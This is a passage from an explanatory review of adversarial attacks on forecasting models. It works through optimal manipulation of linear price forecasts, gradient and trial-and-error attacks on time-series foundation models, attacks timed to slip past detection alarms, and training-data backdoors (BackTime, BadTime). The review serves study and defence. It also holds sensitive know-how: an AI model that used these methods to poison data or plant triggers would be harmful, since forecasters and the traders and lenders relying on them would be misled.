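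Suppose the attacker wants to raise Wednesday's forecast by 0.5, from 0.4 to 0.9. The attacker could lower Monday's value by 0.83 or raise Tuesday's by 1. If the cost of each change is its square, these cost 0.69 and 1.00. Changing both values can cost less, because halving a change quarters its cost. The total cost is lowest when the changes are proportional to the weights, −0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying both weights by 0.5 ÷ (0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.82, gives changes of −0.49 on Monday and +0.41 on Tuesday, at a total cost of 0.41. The forecaster then receives 0.51 and 2.41 instead of 1 and 2.

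The split is best only when cost grows with the square of each day's change. If every unit of change costs the same, the attacker spends less by putting the whole change on Monday, which has the larger weight.

As a side effect, the attack also lowers Friday's forecast by 0.30, from −0.74 to −1.04, while Thursday's barely moves. The change on Friday doesn't matter to a trader whose contract depends only on Wednesday's price, but it matters a great deal if the trader also holds a contract for Friday.

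### Targets the attacker cannot reach

The attacker controls two inputs and the model produces three forecasts, so the attacker can choose any two forecasts but not all three. Friday's forecast is always 0.5 times Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's. Alfeld and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants forecasts of 1 for Wednesday, 10 for Thursday and 10 for Friday. The first two make Friday's forecast 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4, so no data could produce this target. They call the gap between the target and the closest reachable forecast the attacker's "disappointment".

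In this case, the closest reachable forecast to the target, measured by the sum of squared differences, is −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. Even that would require changing Monday's value to about −15 and Tuesday's to about −20, when the unaltered values are 1 and 2. Some forecasts are therefore mathematically reachable only with data that nobody would believe.

The best attack depends on how much the attacker cares about each day. The table compares three attackers who all want to raise Wednesday's forecast by 0.5.

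| Attacker's other wishes | Monday | Tuesday | Effect on Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.49 | +0.41 | +0.50 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Friday must not move | −1.32 | −0.58 | +0.50 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Thursday and Friday should stay put, and all three days matter equally | −0.51 | +0.17 | +0.39 | +0.09 | −0.19 |

Keeping Friday's forecast at the value it would have without the attack requires a much larger change to the data and raises Thursday's forecast. The attacker in the last row accepts a smaller rise in Wednesday's forecast in order to disturb the other days' forecasts less. The gas model has five inputs and ten forecasts, so an attacker who chooses the forecasts for the first five days cannot also choose the other five.

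### The general problem

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs and forecasts. Let f be the list of honest forecasts and δ the list of changes to the inputs. Let A be the matrix, or grid of numbers, that has one row for each forecast day and one column for each input, and whose entries say how far one unit of change in that input shifts that forecast. The altered forecasts are then f + Aδ. In the one-week model, A is the first table in this section turned on its side:

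A = [ −0.6, 0.5 ; −0.3, −0.35 ; 0.21, −0.475 ]

For a model that uses more past values, Alfeld and colleagues obtain these numbers from a matrix that moves the series forward one day, dropping the oldest value and adding the next forecast. Multiplying by this matrix once for each day of the horizon gives all the forecasts.

The attacker has a target t and wants the altered forecasts to be close to it. Alfeld and colleagues measure closeness by squaring each day's miss, multiplying it by a weight for that day and adding up the results. In symbols, with the weights on the diagonal of a matrix W, this weighted distance is:

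(f + Aδ − t)ᵀ W (f + Aδ − t)

The raised T means the list is written as a row so that it can multiply what follows. The attacker chooses δ to minimize the distance plus the penalty for effort, without exceeding the attack budget β.

Multiplying out the distance gives a part that contains δ twice, a part that contains it once, and a constant that the attacker can ignore because no choice of δ affects it. After halving everything, which doesn't change the best choice, the attacker has to minimise:

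½ δᵀQδ + cᵀδ, where Q = AᵀWA and c = AᵀW(f − t)

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic expression subject to linear constraints. The expression is convex, so it has no local minimum worse than the overall minimum. An attacker who can set up the problem can therefore reliably find the best attack with standard software.

If there is no fixed budget and the attacker instead pays a cost of λδᵀHδ, where H describes how expensive each change is and λ how much the attacker minds paying, a formula gives the answer directly. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero:

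Qδ + c + 2λHδ = 0, so δ = −(Q + 2λH)⁻¹ c

For the attacker who cares only about Wednesday and whose penalty is based on the square of each change, the formula gives changes equal to the weights −0.6 and 0.5 multiplied by 0.5 ÷ (0.61 + 2λ). When λ is close to zero, these are the earlier answers of −0.49 and +0.41. At λ = 0.05, the changes shrink to −0.42 and +0.35, and Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.43 instead of 0.5, because the penalty for raising it by the remaining 0.07 would outweigh the benefit to the attacker.

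### Limits on the attacker

Alfeld and colleagues fit three of their examples into this framework. The hacker can send a website only a limited number of false visits per day and cannot remove real ones, so each δ must lie between 0 and β. The trader with a store of fuel has a total limit and can use the store only to inflate past figures, so each δ must be at least 0 and their sum at most β. The paper mill has no fixed limit but pays for every change in its electricity use, so the formula above applies to it.

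In the one-week model, how far an attacker can move the forecast depends on the type of limit they face. Suppose two attackers can only add to the data and want to lower Thursday's forecast. A hacker who can add 0.3 on each day lowers it by 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.195. A trader who can add 0.3 in total does best by adding it all on Tuesday, which lowers the forecast by 0.105.

An attacker who can only add to the data may still be able to lower a forecast. Extra visits on Monday reduce the forecast for Wednesday, because Monday's weight is negative. The same attacker has to add a full unit to Tuesday to raise Wednesday's forecast by 0.5. The squared size of that change is more than twice that of the best unrestricted attack.

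### The largest possible shift

A saboteur making a repulsive attack needs to know the largest shift that a given change can cause. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives an exact answer for linear forecasters. If the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the largest shift that a change of size 1 can cause is the largest singular value of the matrix A, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a list of numbers.

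In the one-week model, a change of size 1 to the data can shift the forecasts by at most 0.92. The saboteur achieves this by lowering Monday's value by 0.64 and raising Tuesday's by 0.77, which raises Wednesday's forecast by 0.77 and lowers Friday's by 0.50. The least harmful change of the same size moves both days up or down together and shifts the forecasts by only 0.50. Random errors therefore do less damage on average than deliberate errors of the same size.

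A longer horizon can make a linear forecast much more sensitive to small changes in the data. Consider a model that multiplies the latest value by a single weight to get the next. If the weight is 0.8, an error of 1 in the latest value shifts the forecast for the tenth day by 0.11. With a weight of 1 the shift is 1, and with a weight of 1.1 it is 2.6. Anand and Pappas found the same pattern in a more general linear forecaster. When feeding forecasts back into the model enlarges errors, the largest possible shift can grow exponentially with the horizon. This cannot happen in a weakly stationary model. Anand and Pappas also trained simple linear predictors on a noisy wave and attacked them. The error rose steadily with the horizon, although these models were almost exactly at the border between shrinking errors and enlarging them.

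### Tests on random models

Alfeld and colleagues compared the exact calculation with two simpler attackers to see how much it gains over them. The random attacker tries 100 arbitrary changes and keeps the best. The greedy attacker makes the best possible change to the latest value, then to the value before it, and so on back through the record. It starts with the latest value because that value directly enters the most forecasts.

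Alfeld and colleagues first built four random models of order 5, with a seven-day horizon, and gave the attackers 1,000 random targets for each. No attacker could change any value by more than a third of the size of a typical daily shock. The best attack must win by definition, but its margin varied from model to model, and the researchers were not sure the margin was worth having. The second-place attacker, always one of the simpler ones, also varied by model.

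They then drew 1,000 different models and ran one attack on each. Here both simpler methods did much worse than the best attack, and the greedy attack was only slightly better than the random one. All the methods sometimes ended far from the target. Because the weights and targets were random, the results describe linear models in general and don't show how vulnerable a model of real prices is.

### The 2014 natural gas experiment

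The gas experiment used prices of the January 2015 futures contract, and the model's ten-day forecast began in mid-September 2014. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike to 15 cents above the average price on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted it to dip to 15 cents below the average on the same days. Both gave each of the other days a tenth as much weight.

The attackers could only raise the five latest prices, not lower them, and by no more than 10 cents in total. This limit is small relative to the prices. EIA's *Short-Term Energy and Winter Fuels Outlook* (2014) put the average price of the January contract at $4.19 over the five days ending October 2, near the end of the forecast period. Ten cents is 2.4 percent of one such price, or about half a percent of the sum of five.

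The attacker who wanted higher forecasts succeeded on both days and came very close to the best forecast that any data could have produced. The attacker who wanted lower forecasts got the dip on the tenth day but fell well short on the fifth. The model could have forecast a dip on the fifth day, so the limits on the attacker must have prevented it. The most likely reason is the ban on reducing prices, because an attacker who can only raise past prices can lower a forecast only by raising a price that has a negative effect on it. But Alfeld and colleagues did not repeat the attack without the ban, so the small budget may also have contributed.

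The weights printed in the paper favour the first and tenth days, not the fifth and tenth, which looks like a slip. If the program used the printed weights, the attacker had little reason to pursue the dip on the fifth day.

A second test on the same prices replaced the total budget with a per-day limit, let attackers move prices in both directions and used 1,000 different targets. The greedy attacker, who adjusts one price at a time, did almost as well as the best attack, even with a limit of 50 cents a day, and the gap closed as the limit shrank. This is worse for forecasters than the results on random models, because an attacker could do nearly as much damage without solving the whole problem.

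The researchers measured forecasts and did not simulate trades, so the experiment cannot show whether a buyer would have paid more because of the altered forecast.

### Attackers who act day by day

In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2020) worked out the best attack for someone who cannot see the whole record in advance. Their attacker changes the quantity the forecaster measures as it develops. The change carries over into the following days, so the attacker has to consider how it will affect later values of that quantity as well as the forecasts.

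Chen and Zhu treat the attack as a problem in control engineering, the study of how to steer a machine along a desired path with little effort. The attacker wants the forecasts to follow a target path while keeping changes to the data small. When the environment and the forecaster are both linear, a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator finds the best attack by working backwards from the last day.

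To illustrate the method, suppose a paper mill's electricity use, measured from its normal level, halves each day unless the mill adds to it, and the electricity company forecasts tomorrow's use as half of today's. The mill starts at its normal level and has two days to bring the forecast up to 1. It tries to minimize the square of the gap between the final forecast and 1, plus a quarter of the square of each day's addition.

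The mill plans the second day first. The best addition that day is 1 minus a quarter of its first-day use. Given this rule, the best addition on the first day is 0.44. The mill then adds 0.89 on the second day, which brings its use to 1.11 and the forecast to 0.56. Adding more would cost more than the smaller miss is worth. The total cost is 0.44, compared with 0.50 if the mill makes its whole addition on the second day.

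The resulting rule adjusts the changes in response to events instead of fixing them in advance. If cold weather pushes the mill's use on the first day up to 0.84, the mill adds 0.79 on the second day instead of 0.89, without having had to predict the weather. As long as such surprises average to zero, the rule also gives the lowest average cost.

For nonlinear models, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control. The attacker plans several days ahead, carries out only the first day of the plan, looks at the result and plans again. An attacker who doesn't know how the environment or the forecaster works can first estimate both from observations (system identification) and then plan with the estimates. Chen and Zhu found their attacks effective in experiments. In every version, however, the attacker can already alter the environment.

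An attacker who acts over several days must also deal with the effects of earlier changes, because an order-5 model uses each price as an input on five successive days. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) criticises earlier attack methods because they may give the same moment different false values in successive forecasts, which nobody could do with real data. In the one-week model, the attacker raised Tuesday's value by 0.41. The next evening, the forecaster predicts Thursday from the values for Tuesday and Wednesday, and Tuesday's weight is now −0.6. The old change therefore lowers the new forecast by 0.25, and the attacker must make a further change to cancel that effect.

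### What the attacker has to know

Alfeld and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the forecaster's model and data. A company that keeps its model private might think that this protects it, but the forecasts themselves can give the model away. Suppose an attacker sees the one-week forecasts of 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and that the model has order 2. The forecasts for Thursday and Friday give two equations for the two unknown weights:

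0.4θ₁ + 2θ₂ = −1

−θ₁ + 0.4θ₂ = −0.74

The only solution is θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = −0.6, the true weights. The attacker can then work out from Wednesday's forecast that Monday's value was 1. Rounding gives little protection here. If the forecaster rounds Friday's forecast to −0.7, the attacker still gets weights of 0.46 and −0.59.

This works only if the attacker can see the forecasts. A trader who keeps them private reveals much less, perhaps only whether they accepted a price. Chen and Zhu's method handles unknown models more generally, but estimating a model requires observations, and an attacker who makes trial changes to get them is more likely to be discovered.

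Anand and Pappas attacked a neural forecaster without estimating its model. The forecaster responds almost linearly to small changes in its inputs, so scaling all the recent values by the same factor scales the forecast by about that factor. The attacker can therefore increase the error to just below the level that sets off an alarm, using only the data and the alarm's threshold. On series such as road traffic, river flow and births, this caused at least 33 percent more error than a standard attack that used the model but moved in small steps. Those small steps made the standard attack weak, so the comparison overstates the method's advantage. The method also uses the true future values to choose the factor, and a real attacker would have to guess them. It doesn't steer the forecast to a chosen value, which is what a trader would usually want.

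Secrecy is therefore a weak defence for a forecaster who publishes forecasts from a simple model, though it works better for a trader who keeps such forecasts private.

### Whether anyone can alter the prices

Getting access to the data is harder in the gas attack. The researchers describe a trader who inflates figures such as the amount of fuel stored or the apparent demand. But the experiment altered settlement prices, and owning stored gas does not let a trader change the prices in the exchange's records.

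The attacker would have to move the price by trading. In the earlier example, 400 contracts trade at an average of $3.06 in the two minutes that decide the settlement value. If the attacker buys another 100 contracts at $3.16 and everyone else trades as before, the average rises to $3.08. The attacker has paid 10 cents too much per unit on a million units of gas, or $100,000, to move one price by 2 cents. Moving it by 10 cents, the full change allowed in the experiment, would cost $500,000 by this method. In practice the attacker would also have to buy up any cheaper offers first.

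The contract in the experiment adds another obstacle because January is not the month nearest to delivery in September. Under CME Group's current procedure, staff work out the settlement values of later months mainly from spread trades, in which a trader buys gas for one month and sells it for another. An attacker would need to distort the price differences between months during the same two minutes.

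A forecaster's copy of the prices may be easier to reach than the exchange. Someone who broke into a data supplier's system could add 10 cents to a price at almost no cost. But the true settlement value is public, so a customer who compared the two would find the change at once. Chen and Zhu do not address these questions, because they assume the attacker already has access.

### Whether past prices are worth using

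The gas model also assumes that past futures prices help predict later ones, which economists have long doubted. Samuelson (2015), in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, first published in 1965, deduced from fairly general assumptions that the next change in a price should be uncorrelated with earlier changes. If traders could predict a rise from past prices, they would buy immediately and push the price up. The best forecast from past prices alone would then be the latest price.

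Alfeld and colleagues did not report how accurate their forecasts were on unaltered data. A much larger study of US gas prices, *Forecasting Natural Gas Prices in Real Time* by Baumeister, Huber and colleagues (2025), suggests that a model like theirs would have done poorly at short horizons. The researchers tested many methods on prices from 1997 to 2024. They forecast the monthly average price for immediate delivery, adjusted for inflation, using only data available at the time. They compared the results with a forecast that repeats the latest monthly average.

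| Method | Squared error 1 month ahead | Squared error 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last daily price of the month | 33% lower | 5% higher |
| Autoregressive model, order 1 | 1% lower | 16% lower |
| Autoregressive model, order 12 | 8% higher | About the same |
| Model with price, production, drilling rigs, storage, industrial activity and weather | 3% lower | 24% lower |

In forecasts one month ahead, the autoregressive models did little better than the benchmark or did worse. Using the last daily price as the forecast was far more accurate. The forecasts were of monthly prices for immediate delivery, so the results do not measure how well a model of order 5 predicts a futures price over ten days. Given these results, though, a serious gas trader seems unlikely to rely on such a model.

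Even when prices are hard to predict, an attacker can easily mislead a forecaster. Someone who uses the latest price as the forecast gives it a weight of 1 and every earlier price a weight of 0. Falsely adding 10 cents to the latest price then raises the forecast for all ten days by the full 10 cents. That price is the only figure the attacker needs to change and the only one the forecaster needs to check, and the exchange publishes it.

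The attacker who wanted lower gas prices in the 2014 experiment would have failed against such a forecaster. That attacker could only add to past prices, which can't lower the forecast of a model that repeats the latest price. The attack partly succeeded because raising some past prices lowered the fitted model's forecast. The model was fitted to only one year of prices, so some of these negative effects may have been due to chance.

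### Forecasters with more inputs

Baumeister and colleagues got better year-ahead forecasts from a model that also used production, storage and weather. Extra inputs can weaken an attack on any single input. If a buyer averages a forecast based on past prices with one based on storage and weather, an attack that moves the price-based forecast by 10 cents moves the average by only 5 cents.

The same mathematics applies if the combined model is linear. Each extra input adds a column to the matrix A, and the attacker solves the same quadratic program, with a limit of zero on changes to any figure they can't reach. Chen and Zhu's work on nonlinear models also covers some of the more complicated forecasters. The main difference is access, since a storage operator submits its own figure, while nobody can cheaply alter the exchange's settlement value.

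Economic data also arrive late, and agencies revise many of the figures. Baumeister and colleagues had to fill the gaps at the end of each series with estimates, as a working forecaster would. A company could submit a misleading figure, let others forecast from it, and correct it in a later revision. By then, someone might already have signed a contract based on the forecast.

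## Attacks on neural forecasters and on training data

The exact calculations in the previous section work only for linear forecasters. Many current forecasters are neural networks, which pass their inputs through several layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between layers. In a neural network, adding 10 cents to a past price may move the forecast by 8 cents on one day and 2 cents on another, depending on the other inputs. No fixed matrix describes these effects, so the attacker has to search for an effective change to the inputs.

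### Following the gradient

Attackers usually search with the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the forecast error would grow if each input rose slightly. A program obtains it by working backwards through the network. Developers train networks with the same calculation, but they use it to adjust the weights so that the error falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the inputs so that the error rises. One step of the standard method, projected gradient descent, is:

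δ_new = clip(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Here δ is the list of changes so far, L is the error, ∇L is its gradient and α is a small step size. Taking the sign moves every input up or down by α, and clipping brings any change that exceeds the attack budget back to the limit. The attacker repeats this step many times. In an attractive attack, L is the distance from the chosen target, and the attacker steps in the opposite direction to reduce it.

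For a linear model, this search finds the same answer as the exact solution, because every local optimum is also a global one. This is not guaranteed for a neural network. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's price change from today's. After a fall, it forecasts a rise of the same size, and after a rise, it forecasts a further rise three times as large. Today's price fell by 1 cent, so without an attack the model forecasts a rise of 1 cent. The attacker can alter today's change by up to 5 cents and wants the highest possible forecast.

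Close to the honest figure, a deeper fall gives a higher forecast, so the gradient leads the attacker to a false fall of 6 cents, which produces a forecast of a 6-cent rise. A false rise of 4 cents would produce a forecast of a 12-cent rise, but the attacker would have to pass through lower forecasts to reach it. Starting the search from several random points reduces this problem. Still, when a gradient attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may have missed its weak point.

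In an early attack of this kind on financial forecasts, Dang-Nhu and colleagues (2020) targeted neural networks that predict a range of possible values with probabilities, including networks that forecast S&P 500 stocks. These models draw many possible futures at random, so the researchers had to estimate the gradient from an average over the draws. Small changes to past prices were enough to mislead the forecasts. More recent studies are a better guide to how newer kinds of model respond.

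### Six foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a large neural network trained on many series from different fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models on eight datasets covering electricity, solar power, road traffic, weather, computer services, sales and births. Each model received the latest 128 values of a series as input.

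The researchers used two main attacks. One followed the gradient, which requires access to the model's weights. The other needed only the model's forecasts. It tried a small change, kept it if the forecast moved in the direction the attacker wanted, and otherwise tried the opposite change. The table shows the error under attack as a multiple of the normal error, from the least to the most affected dataset.

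| Model | Gradient attack | Trial-and-error attack |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 15.6 to 49.8 | 2.0 to 5.0 |
| Moirai | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| UniTS | 1.1 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| TimeMoE | 1.0 to 1.8 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 1.5 to 3.5 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 1.1 to 2.1 |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS sort their inputs into discrete bins, which blocks the ordinary gradient calculation. They are still vulnerable, since a trial-and-error attack roughly doubled Chronos's error on one dataset. Trial and error also did more damage to TimeMoE than the gradient attack did on all eight datasets, so TimeMoE's low figures in the first column partly reflect a poor search by the gradient attack.

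The attacks were larger than the researchers' word "minimal" suggests. They altered the most recent 25 to 100 percent of the inputs, and the limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. The reported results are averages over these settings. Variance measures spread in squared units. If values typically lie 10 units from their average, the variance is 100, and the largest limit would let the attacker move each value by ten times that distance. For a series rescaled to a variance of 1, the same limit would equal the typical distance. By comparison, the attackers in the 2014 gas experiment could add only 10 cents in total to five prices of about $4.

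The largest errors would also be easy to notice. TimesFM's normal error on the electricity data was 27 percent of average consumption. The gradient attack raised this about 28-fold, so a typical forecast was off by more than seven times average consumption. That might satisfy a saboteur, but a trader needs a forecast that the other side of the trade will believe.

Zhang and colleagues also ran attractive attacks, which try to move a forecast toward a chosen target. The targets were forecasts that were upside down, half as large, twice as large or drifting steadily away from the original. Using the gradient, they closed 58 to 80 percent of the distance to these targets for TimesFM and 32 to 64 percent for Moirai. Targets that changed only part of the horizon were harder to reach. The attack closed 27 to 47 percent of the distance for TimesFM and at most 19 percent for Moirai, while the forecasts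 of UniTS and TimeMoE ended up further from the target than before. Leaving the data unchanged would have kept those forecasts closer to the target, so these failures partly reflect the search method. A trader whose contract depends on a single day may not need such precision, because shifting the whole forecast also shifts the forecast for that day.

### Which design choices matter

The most recent input values had the most influence on the forecast, as in many linear models. An attacker who can alter only the last few values can therefore still change the most influential ones.

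The gradient attack usually misled larger versions of a model more easily, perhaps because they offer more directions in which to push the forecast. TimesFM was an exception. Size made no consistent difference to the trial-and-error attack. UniTS resisted that attack best, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several kinds of task at once. But they did not compare it with a version trained on one task, and the six models differ in many other ways.

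The evidence conflicts on whether longer inputs make forecasters more vulnerable. When Zhang and colleagues extended the input from 128 to 512 values and let the gradient attack alter half of them, the forecast error grew more than sevenfold, but the longer input also gave the attacker four times as many values to alter. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, attacks on a different network became weaker as the input grew from 48 to 120 values.

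Anand and Pappas offer a possible explanation from their work on state space models, which keep a running internal summary of the series and update it with each new value. If the updates amplify old disturbances, the possible damage can grow exponentially with the length of the input, but if old disturbances fade, adding earlier values helps the attacker much less. The effect of a longer input may therefore depend on how the trained model handles old values.

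Access to the weights made a large difference for TimesFM, and it may be easy to get. The researchers attacked the versions that developers had released, which anyone can study. If a company uses such a model unchanged, an attacker can get the weights even if the company keeps its own data private.

### Attacks limited by an alarm or by memory

Anand and Pappas let the attacker make any change that did not set off an alarm, whereas most researchers limit the size of the changes. Their rule is more realistic, because a real attacker cares more about avoiding detection than about staying under a numerical limit.

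Their gradient attack on a state space model called Spacetime raised its error nearly sixfold on San Francisco traffic, by 14 percent on river flow, and by only 0.3 percent on US births. The researchers set the alarm separately for each series, so these differences reflect the alarms as well as the forecasters. Even a version they had trained to resist attacks made almost five times its normal error on electricity use. The alarm in that test was strict enough to sound falsely four or five times a month.

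Attackers may also see only recent data and have to act as it arrives. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who knows the model, keeps a short rolling record and alters fewer than 10 percent of time steps. The data were minute-by-minute electricity readings from one household and from 25 houses around Austin, Texas. A neural network forecast the next reading and gave a likely range for it. The attacker acted when this range was unusually wide compared with recent ones.

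The selective attack produced up to 2.42 times as much error as an earlier attack that altered a similar share of steps without selecting which ones. The advantage was largest for small changes. When the researchers tripled the permitted change, the best ratio on the Austin data was about 1.6, and the ratio for one attack on the single household fell to about 1.1.

Part of the advantage may come from errors that the model would have made without the attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues write that their attacker strikes when the model is most confident, but a wide range normally means that the model is uncertain. Many of the chosen moments were peaks in demand, which are hard to forecast even from unmanipulated data. The researchers measured error only at the attacked steps and did not report the model's error at those steps without the attack, so readers cannot tell how much of the 2.42 the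 attack caused.

Choosing when to alter the data may still help an attacker avoid detection. A detector that looked for altered inputs performed worse against the selective attack in every test. Changes stand out less to a forecaster among readings that are already erratic.

### One past for every forecast

Many published attacks give the same reading different false values in successive forecasts, but a real record can hold only one value for each reading. For example, a forecaster that runs every hour on the latest 96 hourly values uses Monday's noon reading in 96 successive forecasts, so an attacker would have to use the same false value in all of them.

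*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes an attack that stays within this limit. For each moment, the attack adds up the gradients from every forecast that uses that moment's value, then makes one change to the value in the direction that raises the forecasts' combined error. No change can exceed 10 percent of the true value. The researchers tested the attack on four neural networks, using data on electrical transformers, electricity use and road traffic.

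They also measured how much of the older attacks' strength came from contradictory histories. The comparison below uses a network called TimesNet on traffic data.

| Attack | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Earlier gradient attacks, with a separate false history for each forecast | 60% to 105% |
| The same attacks, with one of their false values chosen at random for each moment | 1% to 4% |
| Attack designed for one consistent history | 15% |

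For this model, most of the effect disappeared once the attacker had to keep the history consistent, but the comparison covers only one network and one dataset. Across all four networks, the consistent attack raised squared error by an average of 11 percent on the transformer data, 26 percent on electricity use and 10 percent on traffic. One network accounted for much of the electricity result, with a rise of 56 percent. When the researchers prepared the false history on one network and used it against the others, error rose by an average of 6, 8 and 2 percent on the same three datasets.

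Even these figures may overstate what a live attacker could achieve. The method uses the true future values to calculate the error, and it chooses each change knowing the later forecasts that the change will affect. A live attacker would have to guess both. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for true future values by pushing the forecast away from the one the model makes on unaltered data, which an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate at the time.

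The objection matters most for a saboteur who wants every forecast to be wrong for weeks. A trader may need only one wrong forecast, on the day the other side signs a contract. Such a trader can choose the best false history for that forecast and ignore its effect on the next one, so the larger effects remain possible. Someone who intercepts data on its way to the forecaster could also send a different false history each time, but a forecaster who kept yesterday's copy would see that the two differ.

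### Changing what the model learns

Training attacks can work on very simple models. For example, the company in the 2019 paper by Alfeld and colleagues moves profits between quarters. A lender might fit a straight line to five quarters of the company's profit and extend it to forecast the sixth.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Trend per quarter | Forecast for Q6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
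| Honest | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | −0.5 | 7.7 |
| Shifted | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | +0.1 | 9.5 |

The lender uses least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared error. For five quarters, this gives a trend of (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅) ÷ 10, where each y is a quarter's profit. Total profit is $46 million in both rows, but the company has turned a falling trend into a rising one by moving $1 million from the first quarter to the fifth and $1 million from the second to the fourth.

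The sixth-quarter forecast is $1.8 million too high, and the error grows by $0.6 million with each later quarter. Unlike the effect of an input attack on a fixed, weakly stationary model, an error in a learned trend does not fade at longer horizons.

The company can raise the trend without breaking into the lender's computer or inventing a sale. Delaying $1 million of profit by one quarter raises the trend by $0.1 million per quarter, whichever quarter the company chooses. The example uses the equivalent of six such delays. The company has to plan ahead, because it cannot honestly move profit out of a quarter once it has closed the accounts.

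Autoregressive models are harder to attack in this way, because each past value plays two parts in training. It is the outcome that the model should have predicted from earlier values, and then it is an input for predicting later ones. Take a series of 4, 2 and 1 and a model that multiplies each value by a weight θ to get the next. Least squares gives:

θ = (4 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (4² + 2²) = 0.5

If the attacker changes the middle value from 2 to 3, the weight rises to 0.6. Changing it to 4 instead gives a weight of 0.625, and changing it to 5 gives 0.61. Although the model is linear in its inputs, its weight isn't linear in the training data, so the exact solution from the previous section doesn't apply.

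Alfeld and colleagues deal with this by following the gradient through the whole learning process. They calculate how the arranged training data respond to a small change in the original series, then how the learned weights respond to the arranged data, and multiply the two rates of change. The result shows how each original figure affects the finished model through both of its roles. The method also works when the forecaster transforms the data in other ways before learning, as long as the attacker knows the transformation.

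### Backdoors

The company in the lending example changes every forecast the lender makes. An attacker who wants the model to look accurate until a chosen day can instead plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack for multivariate forecasters, which predict several related series together.

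The attacker inserts a short trigger into the training record and replaces the values that follow with a false pattern. After many repetitions, the model learns that the pattern follows the trigger. Later, the attacker writes the trigger into the live data and the model forecasts the pattern. On ordinary data, the model behaves much as it would have without the attack.

Lin and colleagues tested this on road traffic, weather and electrical transformer data. Their trigger lasted four time steps, and the false pattern lasted seven of the twelve steps being forecast. They altered 30 percent of the series, with false patterns starting at 3 percent of the time steps. Each insertion covers eleven successive values, so as much as a third of an affected series could change if no insertions overlapped.

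With the trigger present, the forecasts were on average 44 to 84 percent closer to the false pattern than a clean model's forecasts on clean inputs, depending on the dataset. The attack did little harm to accuracy on clean inputs, where the average error rose from 17.3 to 18.2 on one traffic dataset and fell on some others. The attack also worked when the researchers prepared the false data with one kind of network and the forecaster trained another, but the forecasts then came only 27 percent closer.

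Most of this effect came from repeatedly writing a false sequence after some recognisable signal, and did not require an optimised trigger. On the same traffic data, the average distance from the false pattern was 35.6 for clean models, 22.0 after training with random triggers and 17.5 after training with optimised ones. The optimised trigger was more useful on other data, and its small size matters to an attacker who wants to avoid notice.

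In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended backdoors to longer forecasts. By default, their model used 96 past values of each series to forecast the next 96. They altered 10 percent of the training examples, placing a trigger of 14 values in each of two series and a false pattern at the start of the values to be forecast. They built the trigger from stretches of real data, then refined it with a penalty on abrupt or extreme values.

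Across six networks and seven datasets, the average error measured against the false pattern was 0.72 for clean models, 0.67 for models attacked with the older BackTime method, and 0.29 for models attacked with BadTime. Error on clean inputs rose by only 0.7 percent on average, so a forecaster who tested the model on clean data would see almost nothing wrong. The attack still worked with 1 percent of training examples altered, and it nearly halved the error against the pattern on forecasts of 720 steps.

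The dataset closest to a futures market contained daily exchange rates of eight currencies against the dollar. On this dataset, the average error against the pattern was about 64 percent lower than with clean models. The researchers did not simulate trading on these forecasts, so the result does not measure how much a backdoor would be worth to a trader.

BadTime also gives the attacker much more control than BackTime. Xiang and colleagues assume that a company sends its data to an outside training service run by the attacker. The attacker can then change the training procedure as well as the data, for example by giving extra weight to the altered examples. In a test on one network, the full attack reduced the error against the pattern from 0.78 to 0.31, while the attack with an ordinary training objective reduced it to 0.56. About half the effect therefore depended on control over training,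 which an attacker who only supplies false data would not have.

### The access each attack needs

The attacks differ greatly in the access they assume.

| Attack | Data the attacker must alter | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on one forecast | Recent inputs | The model's weights, or a similar model |
| Trial-and-error attack | Recent inputs | Many test forecasts from the model |
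| Attack with one consistent history | The record, for as long as the attack lasts | The model or a similar one, and a guess about future values |
| Shifting profits between quarters | The company's own accounts | Knowledge of how the lender learns the trend |
| BackTime | The training record, then recent inputs | A substitute model for designing the trigger |
| BadTime | The training examples, then recent inputs | Control of the training process |

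An attacker using a backdoor needs access to the data twice, perhaps years apart, whereas an input attack requires access only once, close to the time of the forecast. The forecaster must also train on the altered record between the backdoor attacker's two points of access. If the forecaster later retrains the model on clean data, the attacker may lose the backdoor before using it. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, further training on half of the original clean data removed 86 to 95 percent of BadTime's effect.

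A backdoor attack through public prices would be difficult because the attacker would have to insert false price movements at many points in a record that others can check against the exchange, and then produce the trigger in live prices. A private data supplier would find this easier because it controls both the historical file and the daily feed, and its customers may have no second copy.

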